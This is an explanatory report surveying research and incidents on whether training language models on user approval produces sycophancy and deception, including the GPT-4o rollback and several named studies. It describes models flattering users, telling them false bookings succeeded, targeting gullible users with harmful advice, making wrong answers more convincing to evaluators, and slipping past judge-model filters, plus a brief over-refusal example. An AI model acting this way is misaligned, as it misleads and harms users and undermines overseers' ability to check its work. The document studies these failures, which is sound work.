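Arena has changed its rules since these disputes, but its April 2026 policy still lets a company test several variants privately and shares the results only with that company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score, but it has done neither.

LMArena marks the score of a model that was anonymous during testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in after the release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 2025. A company that wants a score on the board before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and LMArena removes the score if they differ. Under that rule, it would have removed the experimental Maverick's score, because that version differed from the released model.

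Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025, LMArena made the search ranking without style control the default because it had noticed that style affects votes differently in search. In July 2026, the company launched a ranking that uses no new human votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, this ranking scores models using reward models built on millions of past votes. Such a ranking is quick to produce, but it reflects the voters' tastes and adds the reward models' own mistakes.

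Another addition that month deals with errors more directly. Arena now checks the facts in a sample of the answers people voted on. Software picks out the claims that a web search could settle, and AI search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins a separate factuality comparison, by a margin that depends on the difference. Arena then fits a single set of scores to both kinds of result:

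loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality

The weight w is 0.25, and users have to switch the option on. The votes keep most of the weight because a model scored on factuality alone could do well by making no checkable claims. An answer without such claims beats a false one and can't lose to a true one.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way, and 87% of those in ordinary text conversations were true. An average answer contains about five claims, so there are roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models' factuality and preference scores had only a weak positive correlation. Long answers may be part of the reason, since Arena notes that an answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while containing more errors.

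This seems to conflict with the French data, where votes tracked benchmarks fairly well. Both results can hold, because a model capable of solving hard science problems can still carelessly state falsehoods in everyday conversation, which is what the factuality score measures. That score is also flawed, because AI systems do the checking and it averages over claims, giving all errors the same weight whether they concern a date or a dose.

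Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on factuality rises. Claude and Gemini models tend to fall or stay level, and OpenAI's tend to rise or stay level. xAI's users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor, but Arena found the 4.1 models much less factual than the original Grok 4, which was solidly factual.

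## Does training on approval make models tell people what they want to hear?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

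OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

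Changes that each look harmless can together train a model to agree with users rather than correct them. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores correcting a user 0.5 higher than agreeing, and each of three changes shifts that difference by 0.2 towards agreement. Correction still leads by 0.3 after one change and by 0.1 after two, but after all three, agreement leads by 0.1 and training starts to make it more common. Testing each change separately would miss this, because the model would still be learning to correct people.

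Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is closer to this account, since it blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper describes a training run that left out only the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

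The update had done well in A/B tests before its release. Engineers had picked the handful of candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, out of many, and tried them on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH by hand, and one member told the Times that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

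The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

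The A/B tests may still have been right about the average user, despite the public complaints. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while an A/B test averages over everyone, including casual users. Users may also enjoy flattering answers at first but tire of them after a week, which a short test would miss. OpenAI's statement about short-term feedback suggests the company thought something like this had happened.

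HH is also better evidence that OpenAI failed to measure sycophancy than that human preference and benchmark scores diverge. It was among the best candidates on OpenAI's intelligence tests, and OpenAI hasn't published its benchmark scores. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the March version that replaced it was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it had improved at maths, science and coding, so a model can evidently become more sycophantic while its benchmark scores rise.

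### What annotators reward

Paid annotators' choices can favour agreement too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in a public Anthropic dataset of pairwise choices. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression fitted to these features correctly predicted annotators' choices for about 71% of new pairs, almost the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on that dataset.

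Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of winning. Truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but an effect of that size can still matter. A 56% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which in the muscle example would raise agreement with the error from 30% to 53% at β = 4.

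Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would score a persuasive falsehood above the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write answers endorsing each one, using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored these endorsements above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

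Crowd workers usually preferred the explained corrections too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not necessarily hold the beliefs in question and couldn't look anything up, so the experiment measured how well a persuasive answer can mislead an outsider. It did not measure the effect of enjoying being told you were right, which may influence a user who clicks thumbs-up.

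### How people rate an answer that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that influence directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They focused on social sycophancy, their term for affirming a person's actions or self-image, whether or not the person has made a factual claim. They first gave 11 chat models three sets of prompts and had an AI judge decide whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

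| Prompts | Number | Models affirmed | People affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts by people whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Descriptions of harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | – |

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That wording suggests a relative increase, but the charts show a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or 87%, which is more than twice as often. Cheng and colleagues don't explain where the 49 comes from, though the gaps for the three sets, 48, 51 and 47 points, average 48.7.

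The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. On the advice questions, the median model's 87% endorsement rate is based on only the 885 answers out of 3,027 that did take a side. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose authors had lost the vote.

On those posts, Gemini took the poster's side 18% of the time and Qwen 79%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Both are commercial or widely used models, so chatbots don't inevitably affirm users at a high rate.

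Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. Participants rated the replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the source more. In two of the experiments, they were also 13% more inclined to use it again.

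In the live chats, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, someone who got the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than someone who got the other one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 62% preference for agreement assumed in the muscle example, though comparing different people's ratings isn't quite the same as having someone choose between two answers.

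Despite this advantage, the sycophantic chatbot worsened participants' judgement. In the live chats, it raised people's ratings of how right they had been by 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

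Neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor its stated author (human or AI) made a significant difference to these judgements, though participants rated replies higher when told a human had written them. Style control would therefore probably leave most of this advantage in place, since it adjusts for length and formatting but not for whose side an answer takes.

Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took the user's side with replies that openly disapproved. They included no neutral condition because they had found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. A tactful answer that explained the other person's view might lose much less approval than one that simply said the user was at fault. They argue that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they trained no models, and their experiments show only that users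 would reward sycophancy with higher ratings.

### Warmth training and accuracy

Although tone hardly changed how sycophancy affected people, training a model to sound warmer can change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' answers rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

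| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, which is large given that the original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average and must come from particular models, tasks or conditions.

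Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They also retrained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining on rewritten answers doesn't harm accuracy by itself. However, the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth.

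The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, and GSM8K, a maths benchmark, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A company that ran only those two tests on the larger models would have missed the drop in accuracy on the trivia and medical questions. Those questions also came from standard benchmarks, so a company with a wider set of tests would have noticed the drop. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know which features of a task determine whether warmth lowers accuracy.

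These models learned by imitating the rewritten answers, without any user approval in their training. The study still gives reason to suspect that the models in Meta's heart experiment made more mistakes, especially with unhappy users. Training on users' reactions made that assistant noticeably warmer, but nobody reported its accuracy. However, a reward for warmth might have taught the heart-trained models a different kind of warmth from the one in the rewritten answers.

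### Grok 4.1 became more popular and more sycophantic

xAI measured both popularity and sycophancy for Grok 4.1, though users' clicks may have played little part in its training. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) gives the model's position on LMArena at release, and the model card gives the results of two tests of honesty.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
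| Place on LMArena | 33rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Sycophantic answers | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Lies under pressure | 43% | 49% | 46% |

In the sycophancy test, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks which other element sodium bicarbonate contains and says it may be nitrogen. In MASK, the test of lying, a model responds in a situation that rewards a false statement and gives its view separately. The test counts how often the model's statement contradicts that view. With 1,000 questions, the rise from 43% to 46% could be chance, but the rise to 49% probably isn't.

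xAI says that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that this worked. If so, the rate would have been higher still without that training. The model card doesn't show the rate before and after, so readers can't tell which part of the training caused the increase.

The extra agreement with wrong suggestions can explain very little of Grok 4.1's popularity. If one conversation in twenty contained such a suggestion, a rise in the agreement rate from 7% to 23% would add a sycophantic answer in 0.8% of conversations. Even if every such answer turned a loss into a win, the win rate would rise by less than one percentage point, whereas users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor nearly 65% of the time. General flattery, which this test doesn't measure, could account for more, and so could warmer and better-written answers.

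### When optimisation reduces sycophancy

Optimising for a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of it as they optimised answers with Claude 2's reward model: praising a text more because the user likes it (biased feedback), giving a wrong answer that the user suggested, and repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, studied biased feedback with two open reward models. They asked the chat model OpenChat to comment on poems, first with no opinion from the user, then after the user claimed to like the poem, and then after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. They rated the model as more sycophantic the more its comments followed the user's opinion.

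| Reward model | What it learned from | Method | Effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's | People and AI | Best-of-N | Biased feedback rose, the other two kinds fell |
| Claude 2's | People and AI | Reinforcement learning | Biased feedback and repeated mistakes rose |
| UltraRM | People and AI | Best-of-N | Biased feedback rose |
| Starling-RM | AI only | Best-of-N | Biased feedback fell |
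| Starling-RM | AI only | Reinforcement learning | Biased feedback rose slightly |

The Starling-RM result is the clearest exception. As Papadatos and Freedman used it to choose from more answers, up to 32, the comments followed the user's opinion less. One possible reason is that Starling-RM learned only from an AI's preferences, and not directly from people, who like agreement. But that AI was somewhat sycophantic itself. Starling-RM is also about half the size of UltraRM, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because the two reward models differ in both size and data.

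The training method also seems to matter. With Claude 2's reward model, best-of-N made the model repeat users' mistakes less often, while reinforcement learning made it repeat them more often. Starling-RM showed the same reversal for biased feedback, though the increase under reinforcement learning was small and was measured on only 100 poems. A plausible reason is that best-of-N only selects among answers to each prompt, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so behaviour rewarded in friendly chat can spread to other conversations. Neither study tested this explanation, and in the Claude case the two methods also started from different models.

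These mixed results fit the covariance theorem, and Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favoured agreement on only a minority of prompts.

Training on approval can't be the only source of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during training, but Claude 2's did not. On the hardest misconceptions, they used Claude 2's reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. About 75% of the chosen answers endorsed the misconception, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

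### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to hold back models with behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back on delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

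Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and OpenAI now lets users choose a personality. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests for sycophancy by then, but it also had a commercial reason to make the model more agreeable.

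The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, described a case in which developers deliberately trained a chatbot to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

The figures for GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 don't measure sycophancy in more recent models. Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has its own section on sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses.

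Counting both kinds of failure is useful because a model can score well on many sycophancy tests by disagreeing with everyone. In the test xAI used for Grok 4.1, the user's suggestion is always misleading, so a model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score. That model would still be a poor assistant, because it would also reject the correct suggestions that many users make.

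## Can training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Most sycophancy tests check whether a model agrees with a user's mistake. But models also make their own mistakes, and people are less likely to reward an answer when they notice one. Training on approval can therefore teach a model to make fewer mistakes, or to make mistakes that people don't notice.

Suppose a share c of a model's answers are right, and people accept right answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate f. Then

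approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

The last rate, f, is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people take to be right. When people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, improving accuracy raises approval only slightly. If half the answers are right, and people accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, approval is 50%. Raising f to 60% would lift approval to 60%. To get the same gain from accuracy alone, the model would have to answer every question correctly. If people instead accepted 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, accuracy would only have to rise from 50% to 62.5%.

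### Three minutes to judge an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how these rates changed in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

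Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

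Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: whether the answer is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. They tried three versions of the automatic score, two for reading and one for programming. The reading scores came from two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. There was too little human data for programming, so the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

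| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from the model getting different questions wrong.

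With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance, though they had been only slightly better than chance to begin with. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about fifteen minutes to read. The experiment therefore tested people who could not check an answer properly, as is true of many chatbot users.

On the reading task, about half the answers were right, so a 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted should have raised approval by about 12 points. It rose by only 6.0 and 9.4 points. If the questions in the last row are typical, evaluators must also have accepted fewer of the right answers. Training seems to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which is worse than making all of them more persuasive.

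Carelessness alone does not explain the evaluators' higher error rates. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up. With only ten programmers, the result for that group was only just statistically significant by the usual threshold.

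Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Accuracy went up, and the false-positive rate rose far less. On the reading task, evaluators often found the arguments so unconvincing that they marked themselves as unsure. The extra persuasiveness therefore came mainly from the flawed rewards, and reinforcement learning doesn't produce it automatically.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

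The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. When asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures for the economic gains to Britain and Australia. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also stuck to its chosen answer, whereas before training it often undermined its own case, for instance by arguing for one answer and then drifting into defending the other.

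Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests but still failed most of the official ones. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The evaluator saw that the original model's program was wrong, because its clear layout made the faulty function easy to find, but accepted the trained model's program, whose nested loops were hard to follow. The trained model's wrong programs were generally more complex and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

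However, the programming reward didn't include human opinion. The model learned to pass easy tests, and people who wrote easy tests then missed its errors. This is good evidence about weak checking, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up feedback.

An automatic detector did no better than the evaluators. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these programs the probe did little better than guessing.

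### Could the model have learned the right answers?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the code for the reading task, their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model had answered B in 88.5% of cases.

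They traced the problem to missing information. Training had cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as insufficient. The reward models received none of the story. Their rewards can therefore hardly depend on whether an answer is right, so a model can raise its reward only by making its answers sound right.

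Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Arena-reward version but gave both models the full story. This required a newer chat model, Llama 3.1 8B instead of Llama 2 7B, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the full story, though the new model or the new prompt also made some difference.

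In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say they intended the reward to be flawed. They argue that real judges have no time to check every answer against a long article, and that a reward model without the article simulates such judges. They add that common training software often shortens inputs. Their defence would be stronger if their paper had mentioned either choice. Unlike the reward model, their evaluators also had the passage and could at least look up a quotation. However, the model did become more accurate when the researchers rewarded correctness directly. If that run used the same shortened stories, the stories must have held some useful information.

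The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups and recruited no human evaluators. The model in their rerun was still wrong 28% of the time, and the rerun doesn't show whether people would accept those errors more readily than before. They also didn't retrain the programming model. Its training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, though they say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

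The reading result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on preferences makes models misleading. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that training makes a model more persuasive when the reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are true. Thumbs-up ratings come close to being such a reward when users ask about things they can't check.

### Simulated thumbs-up and false bookings

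Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead those users. One of the group, Micah Carroll, had already co-led a study of this incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct through repeated rounds of KTO, which learns from single yes-or-no labels. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.

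| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Help with bookings | Hearing nothing about errors | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | Taking the risk, which then turned out well | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

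In the booking setting, the model's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error, so the model stopped mentioning it. Sometimes it said the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

The starting model had had safety training and behaved well in most settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

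Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded the model for encouraging their habits, while the others rewarded it for sound advice. Each conversation came with notes on the user's character, which suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

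In another run, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue in the notes was their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes. It was harmful in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

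### Standard tests barely changed

These models' scores on ordinary safety tests often barely changed, even when the models were trained entirely on susceptible users. Williams and colleagues had expected the tests to expose them. They ran two sycophancy tests designed by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, along with RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model completes a sentence offensively. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

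The harmful behaviour did carry over to some new situations, as the model trained on risky advice also lied about bookings. But the sycophancy tests use quiz questions and requests for comments on a piece of work, and include nothing like a gambler looking for permission or a booking tool that fails. They also measure conduct, so they don't show whether the models kept their scores in subjects such as maths and science.

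Reading a sample of conversations may not help much either. If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of users and good advice to everyone else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### Safety data and a judge model fell short

Williams and colleagues added examples from public safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. In the therapy setting, the added data improved the model's scores on the standard tests, but most of the harm remained, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

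They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

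With filtering, the booking model stopped claiming false successes and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often missed this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Judge models wrongly approve some responses, and training favours those responses.

When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it reasoned that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job.

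### How much can simulated users show?

Some of these settings are clearly artificial. The booking tools fail every time, and gambling or skipping medication reliably turns out well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this.

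Real feedback is also much sparser. The simulated users rated every conversation, while users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one message in a thousand. If 2% of messages come from susceptible users, a million messages would contain about 20 hearts from them, and a classifier would struggle to learn a separate rule for them from 20 examples. A billion messages would supply 20,000. A small amount of feedback can also sometimes be enough. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small volume of feedback from ordinary users could spread false information through a model's answers, though those users were trying to mislead it.

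Williams and colleagues also cited Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that real people would respond similarly. Carroll's later critique weakens that support. The evidence from real products is less controlled but points to the same conclusion. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the above-average share of thumbs-up in Claude conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

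### Shoppers who learned the truth later

The more recent *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had real people use a shopping assistant trained on simulated approval. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them, for example whether a television had 8K resolution. In training, a larger Llama model played the customer and chose which of two conversations it preferred. It chose at the end of the chat for one version of the assistant, and for the other only after finding out whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

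Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two assistants. They rated that assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |

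A benefit of 1 means buying the cheapest suitable product, 0 means buying nothing and −1 means buying something unsuitable. The shoppers' first ratings were almost identical, so thumbs-up feedback at the end of the chat could not have distinguished the helpful assistant from the misleading one.

The human part of the study didn't include the original, untrained assistant, so it doesn't show how much training on immediate ratings worsened the advice people received. In the simulations, satisfaction rose during that training while the benefit to the customer fell. The participants were also playing a role, shopping to requirements they were given, with none of their own money at stake.

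Standard tests would also have missed this change. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, training on immediate ratings lowered the average hallucination score from 0.44 to 0.43 (higher is better) and raised the sycophancy score from 0.685 to 0.700 (lower is better).

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the information Llama 3 8B had about the cheapest product and counted how often it told the customer that the product had the feature they wanted.

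| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it took to be true. These estimates changed less than its claims did, which suggests that the model still had much of the right information but no longer reported it reliably. Many knowledge benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a model could keep its score on them while giving customers worse information.

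Literally true but misleading statements also became more harmful to shoppers. Before training, the benefit to the shopper was 0.49 lower when an answer contained such a statement. After training, it was 0.89 lower.

### Would newer models do the same?

All these experiments trained small models from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since tested how persuasive newer models are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reports experiments on public policy, finance and health that measured changes in what participants in the United States, Britain and India believed and did. Such measurements can show how far a model sways people, but not whether training on approval made it more persuasive.

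A stronger model could make its wrong answers more convincing, but it also gives fewer of them. If 95% of its answers are right, raising the share of wrong answers that get approved from 40% to 70% adds only 1.5 points to its overall approval rate. If half are right, the same change adds 15 points. The incentive to hide mistakes should therefore weaken on questions that newer models usually get right, but remain strong on hard questions whose answers neither the user nor the reward model can check.

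## Could the benchmarks be what is wrong?

When users prefer a new model but its benchmark scores stay flat, the model may still be better. Benchmarks leave out much of what users notice, and researchers have recently found serious faults in several of the best-known ones.

### What users notice and tests leave out

Most benchmark questions are complete and carefully worded, but people's requests often aren't. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write as human users do, phrasing requests loosely and refining them as the conversation goes on. In tests on maths and coding problems, GPT-4o succeeded 57.4% of the time with this simulated user, compared with 74.6% with a less realistic one. A model that got better at handling such users would please people without scoring higher on a benchmark with carefully worded prompts.

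Most benchmarks also stop after one answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in the WildChat conversations. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts to clarify a request or correct an answer. A model that gets the answer right sooner is therefore better in a way users will notice.

The right length and level also depend on who is asking. Jin and colleagues inferred from the chat histories of 5,000 WildChat users that 50% wanted full, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones. About 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model can tell these users apart, or whether it refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program because the request contains the word "kill".

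Programming allows a more direct check because experts can review the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing where the changes came from. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that uses automatic tests to check each fix. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

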